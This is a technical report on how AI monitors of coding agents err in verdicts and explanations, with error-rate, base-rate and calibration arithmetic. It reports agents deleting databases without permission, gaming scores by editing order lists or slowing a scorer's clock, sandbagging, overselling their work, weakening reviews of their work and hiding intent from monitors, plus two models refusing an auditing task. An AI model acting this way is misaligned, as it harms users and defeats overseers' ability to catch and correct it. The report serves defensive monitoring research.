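# Why an AI monitor's mistaken verdicts and its mistaken explanations need different safeguards

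## What a monitor reports and how each part can be wrong

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads a record of what another AI system or a person has done and decides whether to flag it for attention, block it or let it pass. This decision is the monitor's *verdict*. Companies use monitors where there is far more activity than people could read. The monitor is usually a large language model given written instructions about what to look for. The AI system whose behavior it reads is the *monitored model*, and everything the monitor receives about one case, such as messages, actions and results, is the *case record*. Many monitors also write an *explanation*, which is text that gives a reason for the verdict, and some return a confidence score for the verdict.

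A monitor's verdict can be wrong while its explanation is accurate, or right while its explanation is wrong. If a monitor catches a real offense but describes a different one, a count of its correct verdicts will still include that case.

### Where monitors work and what they return

Coding agents write and run code, and a monitor now often approves their actions in place of the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model can do this review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists this as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, inside the company, the monitor stopped an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software). Queued deletions would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips. OpenAI's *How we detect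 frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, in order: activation probes, which read a model's internal numerical states, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation, and a human response.

In content moderation, the monitor reads a chatbot's reply and decides whether it is harmful. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a test set of 3,010, pairing a harmful reply with a harmless one to the same request. In code security review, the monitor reads source code and gives a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". In grading, a language model acting as judge picks the better of two answers or marks a single answer true or false.

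A monitor's simplest output is a one-word verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that starts with a fast filter, which answers yes or no on whether to block an action and gives no reasoning. Only a yes triggers a second pass, in which the model writes out a chain of thought (step-by-step text before the answer) and then decides. Yang and colleagues tested one format that asked the monitor for only a yes or no and another that asked it to quote the evidence whenever it found misbehavior. When a monitor passes a case at Claude Code's first step or under the quoting format, it gives no explanation, so an auditor has no reasoning to inspect if the monitor missed misbehavior.

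A monitor can also return only a confidence score. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes one that runs when an agent calls a tool. It reads the context, the tool's specification and the proposed action, then scores how far to trust the call. A low score warns the reader that something may be wrong but doesn't identify the problem. Other systems add an explanation after scoring. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), several model calls each score an output, and the explanation shown to the user is the text from whichever call gave the lowest score.

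### One deleted database, four outcomes

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a test environment, and the agent deletes the company's customer database, which nobody had given it permission to touch. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported a similar case in which an agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. Anthropic grades sessions on a ten-point harm scale, where deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

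The monitor is right to flag the case, but it gives a false reason: it says the agent was stealing passwords, and the case record shows no theft. In other cases, the verdict can be wrong and the reason true, both can be wrong, or both can be right.

| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag (right verdict)** | "The agent deleted the customer database. The user had asked only for a tidy-up of the test environment." | "The agent was stealing passwords." |
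| **Pass (wrong verdict)** | "The agent deleted a database after the user asked it to tidy up." | "The user approved deleting the customer database." |

When a flag is correct and the reason given for it is true, the database's owner can immediately restore a backup and remove the agent's permission to delete. The only remaining burden is the effort of reading the flag.

With the false explanation about passwords attached, the same flag misleads the people who respond to it. The security team may reset passwords and look for a leak while the customer database stays down and the agent keeps the permission that let it delete the database. Or a reviewer may look for the theft, find none and close the case as a false alarm, even though the verdict was correct. A false reason can also misdirect the monitored model. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent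 receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. If the reason given is password theft, the agent has no cause to stop deleting data.

Security reviews can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual audit that found false or uncheckable reasons behind many correct verdicts. In one example, a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it again. The model named the right type of bug but blamed a helper function that released the memory only according to an outdated comment. The memory was actually released a few lines further down, so an engineer who patches the helper function leaves the bug in place.

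When the monitor allows the deletion and describes it accurately, the database's owner loses the data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a forced overwrite or a deletion, but had accepted something in the conversation as consent that did not cover it. For example, a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. This pattern rests on few cases, since the monitor missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions in the test set. The monitor can also block a deletion that the user did order, while accurately reporting that the agent tried to delete a production database. The user's work is then interrupted. In both cases a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting the mistake, because the explanation gives the facts correctly and only the verdict drawn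 from them is wrong.

An invented approval is worse for the owner because it answers the question a reviewer would ask before closing the case. In a small real example from grading, reported in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge was given the answer "Chad" to a question about which North African country's flag was plain green. It marked the answer true and added that Chad's flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle". The right answer was Libya. The judge reversed its verdict when given search results, so one false belief had caused both the wrong verdict and the wrong explanation, and correcting it fixed both. Search results do not always help. The paper also lists cases in which the retrieved text held the relevant evidence and the judge still got the verdict wrong.

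### Three questions about an explanation

"True" and "false" are too coarse for explanations. An auditor has three things to ask.

An explanation is *grounded* when the case record supports all its factual claims. A claim that might be true still fails if nothing in the record supports it. Hu and colleagues found a model declaring a piece of operating-system code safe because, by "an accepted kernel convention", a certain function always receives valid input. The model may be right about the convention, but the code it had received did not show this, and a reviewer with the same code could not have checked it.

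*If the explanation's claims are true, do they justify the verdict under the policy?* The policy is the set of rules the monitor applies, such as a rule that an agent may not delete data unless the user has approved that deletion.

*Is it faithful?* A faithful explanation reports what actually moved the monitor to its verdict.

In the case of the deleted database, an explanation can be grounded and still fail to justify the verdict. "The agent deleted a database after the user asked it to tidy up" is grounded, but it doesn't justify a pass, because a request to tidy up isn't approval to delete customer data. The reverse can also happen. "The agent was stealing passwords" would justify a flag if it were true, but it isn't grounded.

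An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led to the verdict. This is separate from whether it is grounded and whether it justifies the verdict. Suppose the monitor flags the deletion and correctly states that the agent deleted the customer database without permission. An auditor then renames one file in the record from "passwords_old" to "notes_old", leaves the deletion in place, and runs the monitor again. This time the monitor passes the case, so the original verdict depended on the file name. The original explanation was grounded and justified the flag, but it was not faithful. It was *confabulated*, which means it was made up to fit the verdict and presented as the reason for it. The term does not imply intent to deceive.

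An explanation can also be faithful to the monitor's reasoning but false about what happened. The monitor might misread a routine backup of a password table as theft, flag the case for that reason, and report that reason. The explanation then helps the auditor find the command that the monitor misread. But a monitor that flagged the case because of the deletion could produce the same sentence about stealing passwords, and that sentence would misreport its reasons. Fixing the misreading requires improving how the monitor reads commands, whereas the monitor that caught the deletion read well enough and needs a fix to how it reports its reasons. The auditor can't tell from the wording which fault occurred.

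Reading the monitor's chain of thought does not settle it either. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) cites earlier findings that such text does not reliably reflect a model's internal computations, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release only summaries of it through their APIs. If Anthropic relied on what its monitor wrote to conclude that the monitor had "identified the danger" in cases it missed, that diagnosis is only as reliable as the monitor's text.

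### Why one score cannot cover both

To score a verdict, an auditor compares it with a label, the answer that people have recorded as correct for that case. The auditor makes one comparison per case and calculates error rates from the totals. Labels can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software bug that caused a contract to be labeled compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. An agent correctly flagged the gap, and the scoring system counted the flag as a false positive. In principle, the auditor can fix such an error by correcting the label and scoring the verdict again.

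Checking a verdict requires a label, but checking an explanation requires one method for its claims about the case and another for its claims about the monitor. Suppose a monitor reports, "I flagged this because the agent deleted the customer database, which the user had not approved." An auditor can use the record to check whether a deletion took place, whether the database held customer data, and whether approval was missing. The explanation also relies on a rule, which the auditor can look up in the policy. But "because" introduces a claim about why the monitor flagged the action, which neither the record nor the policy can confirm. Testing that claim requires experiments on the monitor, such as changing the record and seeing whether the verdict changes.

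*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows formally, in a neighboring setting, why partial checks miss errors. A language model hands a problem to a solver, a program that returns a verified verdict *v*, and then writes an answer that restates the verdict and asserts a conclusion. The answer is bad when its conclusion differs from ρ(*v*), the conclusion that *v* warrants. A check that compares only the restated verdict with *v* must accept any answer that repeats *v* correctly and then concludes the opposite, because the two items match just as they would in a good answer. A check that compares only the conclusion with the restated verdict must accept any answer that misreports *v* and then reasons consistently from the error. Better engineering can't fix either check, because its inputs lack the information needed to tell good answers from bad. Comparing the conclusion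 with ρ(*v*) catches both faults, but this requires a verified verdict, which the auditor of an ordinary monitor seldom has.

One could object that measuring verdicts alone would be enough, because a monitor has to understand a hard case to reach the right verdict, and the same understanding should produce a true explanation. A monitor that is good at one would then be good at the other. The example of Chad's flag fits this view.

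The evidence so far mostly goes against the idea that good verdicts and good explanations come from one general skill. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as judges and examined only their correct verdicts. They counted a reason as good if it identified the relevant error or point of comparison instead of just restating the verdict. On a hard set of 245 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a good reason 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44.4%, so more than half of Flash's correct verdicts lacked one. This doesn't cleanly refute the general-skill idea, because Pro was also much better than Flash at spotting overstated claims. Hu and colleagues found that flaws in reasoning were as frequent behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, which is harder to reconcile with that idea. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found that monitors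 of long-running agents can be better at retrieving evidence but worse at understanding the decision the evidence is about.

All three results concern claims about the case, where the doubt is most plausible. The doubt is less plausible for faithfulness, because a monitor could be right about every database it reads and still have no reliable way to report which detail decided its verdict.

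## Counting wrong verdicts

Comparing a monitor's verdicts with the labels gives four possible results: a bad case flagged, a bad case passed, a harmless case flagged and a harmless case passed. All the error rates come from counting these results. The counts are only as accurate as the labels, which depend on a definition of what the monitor should catch.

### Defining the violation and collecting cases

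An instruction to "flag destructive actions" doesn't settle whether deleting a database is a violation. The auditor still has to decide whether a request to tidy up counts as approval, whether a failed attempt counts as a violation, and whether three deletions in one session are one violation or three. A usable rule would be: "The agent deleted, or tried to delete, data that it had not created and that the user had not named for deletion." Under this rule, the auditor counts each action separately, including failed attempts.

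Rules for real use are longer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. One set of rules covers "overselling", where an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. The judge must list the agent's claims, look for evidence of each in the transcript, and decide whether the claim would mislead a reasonable user. The team tried the rules on 100 random sessions, checked the severe flags by hand, and rewrote the rules. It then had a second model argue against every severe flag, reviewed the disagreements, and revised the rules again.

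Each bad case in the test set needs a similar but harmless counterpart. For the deleted database, this could be a session in which the user wrote "delete the customer database" and the agent ran the same command. A monitor that flags every deletion will catch the bad case but also flag the harmless one. Yang and colleagues built pairs in which a misleading hint sways a model's answer, and they kept an example only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.

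Honest failures are often the hardest harmless cases for a monitor to judge. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested monitors on an agent that had to check delivery orders and could see its score, the percentage of orders on its list marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list, but ordinary mistakes could also leave the score higher than its real progress. To label an episode, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions, undid any suspected cheating in the final state and recalculated the score. In one illustration, an honest failure and a cheat both showed a score of 100% with only half the work done correctly. The recalculated score was still 100% for the honest failure but fell to 50% for the cheat.

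### Miss rate and false alarm rate

The auditor can now calculate two rates:

miss rate = bad cases passed ÷ all bad cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Each rate has its own denominator, so adding harmless cases to the test doesn't change the miss rate. But a rate based on fewer cases is less certain. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

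The rates also depend on what the monitor can read. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model looked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without properly doing the task. The model received the task, the agent's actions and the reported outcome, but no records from the system that computed the score. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than chance. An auditor shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one test set, with one kind of case record, will hold elsewhere.

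### When experts disagree about the label

Suppose the user wrote "get rid of anything we don't need" and the agent deleted a table that nobody had opened for a year. Two careful people could label that case differently.

Some test builders drop the cases that experts disagree on. Yang and colleagues built a test for specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is set or scored instead of doing what the task was for. They labeled a response as gaming only when both of their expert annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real work, where the monitor would face disputed cases too. Transluce kept such cases and marked them as "tough calls", which the rules in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* define as cases where repeated judgments would go each way about half the time.

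Disputes are more common when the definition refers to intent. *Misalignment classifiers* describes an agent that sends unchecked text to a database function, creating a security hole. If the agent's notes call this "a great opportunity to escape", its intent is clear. Without the notes, the same code could be an honest mistake. Anyone trying to get past the monitor would remove the notes, so the cases it misses tend to be ones that nobody can label with confidence. A definition based on what happened to the data avoids much of this difficulty, but it treats careless and malicious deletions alike.

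An auditor who keeps the disputed cases can report a range of error rates. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 agreed bad cases and flags 20 of 1,000 agreed harmless ones and 8 of 20 disputed ones. If the disputed cases all count as bad, the miss rate is 22 out of 120, or 18%. If they all count as harmless, the miss rate stays at 10% and the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.7%.

Simple labeling mistakes can also distort a monitor's measured error rate. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, contains 10,919 agent transcripts, of which 8,229 are presumed harmless but unreviewed. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled transcripts and appear to have a false alarm rate of around 6% on that portion, so METR reports monitor results only for transcripts that people have reviewed.

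### One hundred thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.5% of those actions are bad (the *base rate*). The monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad actions** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Harmless actions** | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 450 ÷ 2,440, or about 18%, so more than four flags in five are wrong. The monitor handles 98% of harmless actions correctly, but there are 199 harmless actions for every bad one, so the 2% of harmless actions it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of bad actions it catches. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewing the day's flags takes about 203 hours.

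With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
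| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

The bottom row matches a test set made of pairs, where half the cases are bad. A monitor with 98% precision on such a set can have 18% precision in use.

Real base rates vary about as much as those in the top rows of the table. In a public collection of coding sessions, Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens the review of its work without permission, in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. A judge model flagged these sessions, so the figures include its errors, but a gap this wide would cut the share of the example monitor's flags that are right from nearly half to about one in twenty-five.

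When violations are rare, catching more of them raises precision only slightly. If the example monitor caught all 500 bad actions, its precision would reach only 20%. For half its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%.

### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more bad cases and flags more harmless ones, whether or not the scores work as probabilities. The operator can compare thresholds by their expected cost:

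daily cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a higher threshold would raise the example monitor's miss rate to 20% and cut its false alarm rate to 0.5%. The company would then miss 100 bad actions a day instead of 50 and get about 498 false alarms instead of 1,990. Each additional miss would spare it about 30 false alarms, so the higher threshold is worth choosing only if a miss does less harm than about 30 false alarms. Losing a customer database is far worse than having to do 30 five-minute reviews, but leaving behind a stray temporary file is less serious, so an operator may want separate thresholds for the two kinds of action.

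The number of reviewers sometimes determines how many false alarms are acceptable. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance or sabotage by the monitored model.

The same trade-off appears between models. Yang and colleagues tested 22 of them, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, on the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench, published in January 2026. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). The relationship is only moderate, so some monitors can beat others on both measures. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the better balanced. Most of the open-source models missed a large share of the bad cases, with miss rates as high as about 70%. The team mainly tested models that cost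 under $10 per million output tokens, so the results describe cheap monitors from around the start of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Rewriting the monitor's instructions often reduces missed cheating only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples, its miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, but its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. Asking it to quote evidence had a similar effect. Kezendirane found the same trade-off with a small Llama model, which caught 13 of 14 cheating episodes and flagged 20 of 35 honest failures under one set of instructions, but caught 4 and flagged no honest failures under another.

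Changing the model helped more. Given the same inputs as the Llama model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 cheating episodes and flagged one honest failure. With only 14 episodes, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 84%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A simple program that checked for the two known ways of cheating caught all 14, also with one false alarm. Where a violation is easy to specify, an operator should write a fixed check for it and use the model for everything else.

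### The study of AI auditors

OpenTools reported in November 2026, in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The article is based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which uses "AI auditors" for what this report calls monitors.

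Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests on the MALT transcripts, keeping close to METR's original instructions. The collection includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking and 1,014 transcripts reviewers confirmed as harmless. Most of the sandbagging is artificial, because METR told a model to sabotage its task and then edited mentions of that instruction out of the model's reasoning. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson also added a second set of transcripts, showing risky behavior by agents working for real users.

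At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools reports a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. The reward hacking result is well above the 87% that METR's own best monitor reached at the same false alarm rate a year earlier. Some of that gap may come from the choice of transcripts, because METR publicly released only 7,179 of them. Estimates from a set with about a hundred bad cases are also noisy.

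A monitor that raises 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches has a precision of 40%. If it catches 98% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, that precision implies that about 3.3% of cases are bad. At the running example's base rate of 0.5%, the same monitor would produce 490 correct flags and 4,975 false alarms a day, for a precision of 9%. If it caught only 87% of bad cases, its precision would be 8%. Raising the catch rate from 87% to 98% therefore stops dozens more bad actions a day but barely changes the proportion of false alarms among the flags reviewers see. METR warns that the share of bad transcripts in MALT is not a useful guide to how common such behavior is, so an operator has to get the base rate from somewhere else.

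### Estimating the base rate from flags

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are a poor fit where an operator must catch nearly every violation, but very useful for estimating how common violations are. Such an estimate needs a correction, because the raw flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

Solving for the base rate gives:

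*b* = (flag rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It works whenever *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. In the running example, the monitor flags 2.44% of actions, nearly five times the true share of bad ones. The correction gives (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.02) = 0.0044 ÷ 0.88 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the true share.

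The example assumes that the auditor knows the error rates exactly. If the 2% came from 20 false alarms in 1,000 harmless test cases, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%. At the low end, the estimated base rate is also 1.3%, while at the high end it is negative and the auditor would have to treat it as zero. With 10,000 harmless cases, the estimate narrows to between about 0.2% and 0.8%. An error in the miss rate changes the estimate much less. Using 20% instead of 10% raises it only from 0.5% to 0.56%.

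Hall and Thompson's advice therefore works best where violations are fairly common compared with false alarms. Where violations are rare, the auditor needs thousands of harmless test cases drawn from ordinary traffic. A false alarm rate measured on harmless cases that closely resemble violations will usually be too high, so the formula will subtract too much.

### When to test again

Reviewers can track a running monitor's precision by reading its flags. Misses are much harder to find, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out, because nobody can read everything the monitor passed. In the running example, 50 of the 97,560 passed actions are bad, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain one about half the time at best. The auditor therefore has to rely on the test set for the miss rate, and that set becomes outdated as behavior changes.

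Yang and colleagues tested how well a monitor handles unfamiliar misbehavior. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on new cases of that kind fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code. When they trained the model on their full collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of gaming cases of a kind it had not seen, compared with 49% before any training. Training on answers swayed by misleading hints reduced misses almost everywhere, but the monitor then flagged 64% to 93% of harmless cases.

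Such a rise in misses could mean that the model has almost stopped flagging that kind of case, as happened with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 43% to 90%, while its false alarm rate on the same kind of task fell from 47% to 1%. Someone watching only the false alarm rate would have thought the model had greatly improved.

An untrained monitor can have the same weakness. Kezendirane wrote episodes with a new trick, in which the agent raises its score by adding easy orders to its list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 episodes and none of 25 more, even when its instructions defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress. In most of the first 5, it described the extra orders accurately but still called the episode an unfinished task.

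An auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever the monitored model gets new tools or a new version, or the monitor or its instructions change. The auditor should also add cases of each newly discovered kind of violation to the test set, along with matching harmless cases.

### Perfect counts with false explanations

None of the formulas above uses the monitor's explanation, so every count would stay the same if every explanation were false.

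METR describes one such miss. An agent had to make a program faster, and it altered the clock so that it ran a thousand times more slowly for the scorer. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. This counts as one miss in the miss rate, just as it would if the monitor had given no explanation.

Counting wrong verdicts can also miss wrong explanations that accompany correct verdicts. The small Llama monitor that did poorly on Kezendirane's main test flagged all 25 new episodes of the extra-orders trick and none of 25 honest look-alikes, so its miss rate and false alarm rate were both zero. Yet every explanation it gave for those 25 flags misdescribed what the agent had done. In an earlier run of the same test, it had claimed that the agent removed required orders from the list, when the agent had added orders. Kezendirane then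 gave the monitor the same episodes with extra structured evidence about each change to the list, and it flagged 15 of the 25 honest look-alikes as well.

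## Calibrating the monitor's confidence

Error rates describe a monitor's verdicts as a group, but an operator deciding whether to act on a particular flag wants to know how likely that flag is to be right. Many monitors attach a confidence score for this purpose.

A monitor is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. About 80% of the flags it raises with 80% confidence should be correct. Some monitors instead report the probability that a case is bad, which equals their confidence in the verdict when they flag the case. When they pass it, their confidence is 100% minus that probability.

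### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an auditor groups labeled verdicts by their stated confidence and calculates the share that were correct in each group. The result is a *reliability table*. Here is one for 1,000 invented flags:

| Stated confidence | Flags | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20 points |
| 80% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 20 points |
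| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |

This monitor is overconfident in every row. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of flags in each row:

ECE = (200 × 20 + 300 × 20 + 500 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 15 points

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each flag and its outcome, which is 1 if the flag is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a correct flag adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 to the total before averaging. The score for the table is 0.225.

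A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Since 660 of the 1,000 flags are correct, a monitor that attached 66% to every flag would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would give the operator no help in choosing which flags to read. The Brier score separates the two qualities, because it splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.025 − 0.0244 + 0.2244

Reliability is the average squared gap. Resolution measures how far the rows' shares of correct flags spread around the overall 66%. Uncertainty depends only on that overall share (0.66 × 0.34). The constant score of 66% has a Brier score of 0.224, about the same as the monitor's. But the auditor can lower the monitor's Brier score to 0.200 by correcting its gaps, while no correction can give the constant score any resolution.

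Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this contrast in a small model that answered questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 7 points but a resolution of only 0.012, and it took just eight different values across 10,705 answers. A classifier trained on the model's internal state was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 22 points, but much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.064.

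An auditor should also measure calibration separately for flags and passes. The example monitor in the previous section gets 97,960 of its 100,000 daily verdicts right. If it attached 99% confidence to all of them, its ECE would be about one point, even though only 18% of its flags are correct.

Each row also needs enough cases. If the 90% row held only 20 flags and 16 were correct, the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the monitor was overconfident.

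### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the monitor for one. This works with any model, but the scores tend to be too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o gave most of their judgments 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 39 and 47 points, depending on the method used to obtain the score. Newer models don't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

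An operator can instead read the *token probability*. When a language model is about to write its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the operator compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared token probability with stated confidence on nine safety test sets, using the open model QwQ-32B. They set each threshold to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1%. Without a chain of thought, token probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts and stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine sets, stated confidence caught none. If a model states only a few round numbers, the operator has few thresholds to choose from, and possibly none that gives a false alarm rate near 1%.

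Reasoning before the verdict removes much of this advantage. When QwQ-32B wrote a chain of thought first, the catch rate from token probabilities fell to 16.8%. In one example with a smaller model, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. By the time the model gives its verdict, its reasoning already favors one answer, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of a reasoning monitor's scores were at one extreme or the other. Reasoning raised overall accuracy in the tests by Chegini and colleagues, so an operator may still want it for the verdict. If the monitor gives a quick answer first, as Claude Code's does, the operator could take the score from that answer.

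The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on which words the operator includes in it. Alves and Vermeersch compared pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer scored higher 80% of the time when they averaged token probabilities over the answer itself, but only 64% of the time when they averaged over everything the model wrote. This suggests leaving the explanation out when calculating a monitor's confidence in its verdict.

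A third source of confidence scores is agreement between repeated runs. The operator runs the monitor ten times on the same case, and if eight runs return "flag", the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute, and if the monitor misreads a command the same way every time, the confidence will be 100% despite the error.

Finally, an operator with access to the model's internals can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the verdict is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared probes with stated confidence and agreement over ten runs. The judges had to pick the better of two answers. These are the ECEs for one of them, Llama 70B:

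| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 13.1 points | 20.2 points | 2.5 points |
| PPE Preference | 12.1 points | 22.3 points | 4.7 points |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 points | 22.4 points | 7.7 points |
| RewardBench | 4.5 points | 4.1 points | 6.7 points |

The team trained the probes on data from the two PPE sets, so JudgeBench and RewardBench test how well they generalize to other data. RewardBench was the only set on which the probe had a higher ECE than the other two methods. Its cases are easier, and judges are right so often that their usual high confidence matches their accuracy.

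The probe had a much lower ECE than stated confidence, but it would have given an operator almost no help in deciding which verdicts to recheck. On JudgeBench, both methods ranked a correct verdict from Llama 70B above an incorrect one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Correcting the scores

If only 80% of the flags that a monitor scores at 90% confidence are correct, the operator can *recalibrate* the monitor by relabeling those scores as 80%. The auditor fits this correction on one set of labeled cases and checks it on another, because checking it on the same cases would usually make it look more accurate than it is.

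*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected score = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)

Here logit(*s*) is the logarithm of *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), and σ turns the result back into a probability. For the table of 1,000 flags, the best fit is about *a* = 1.01 and *b* = −0.89, which changes 60% to 38%, 80% to 63% and 90% to 79%. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that only divides the logit by one number. In Na's tests, it cut the ECE of a monitor that gave verdicts without reasoning from 4.3 to 1.5 points.

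*Isotonic regression* fits steps instead of a smooth curve, requiring only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. On the example table it gives exactly 40%, 60% and 80%. When labels are scarce, though, the steps can fit chance patterns in the sample. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) had only 60 cases for calibrating a monitor of agents' planned actions. Isotonic regression gave a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041), but they chose Platt scaling because it had the lowest ECE, 1.3 points, and was more stable on so few cases.

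Platt scaling with a positive *a* changes the scores but not their order, so the review queue stays in the same order. But the operator has to move the threshold along with the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, kept a fixed rule of accepting answers scored at 50% or above. Platt scaling pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of the decisions rose by more than 40%.

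### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A monitor *abstains* when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding. In the example table, the operator could act automatically on the 500 flags in the 90% row and send the other 500 to reviewers. This would lower the error rate among automatic decisions from 34% to 20%. Na's monitor did better. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% after it set aside the half of its cases with the lowest confidence.

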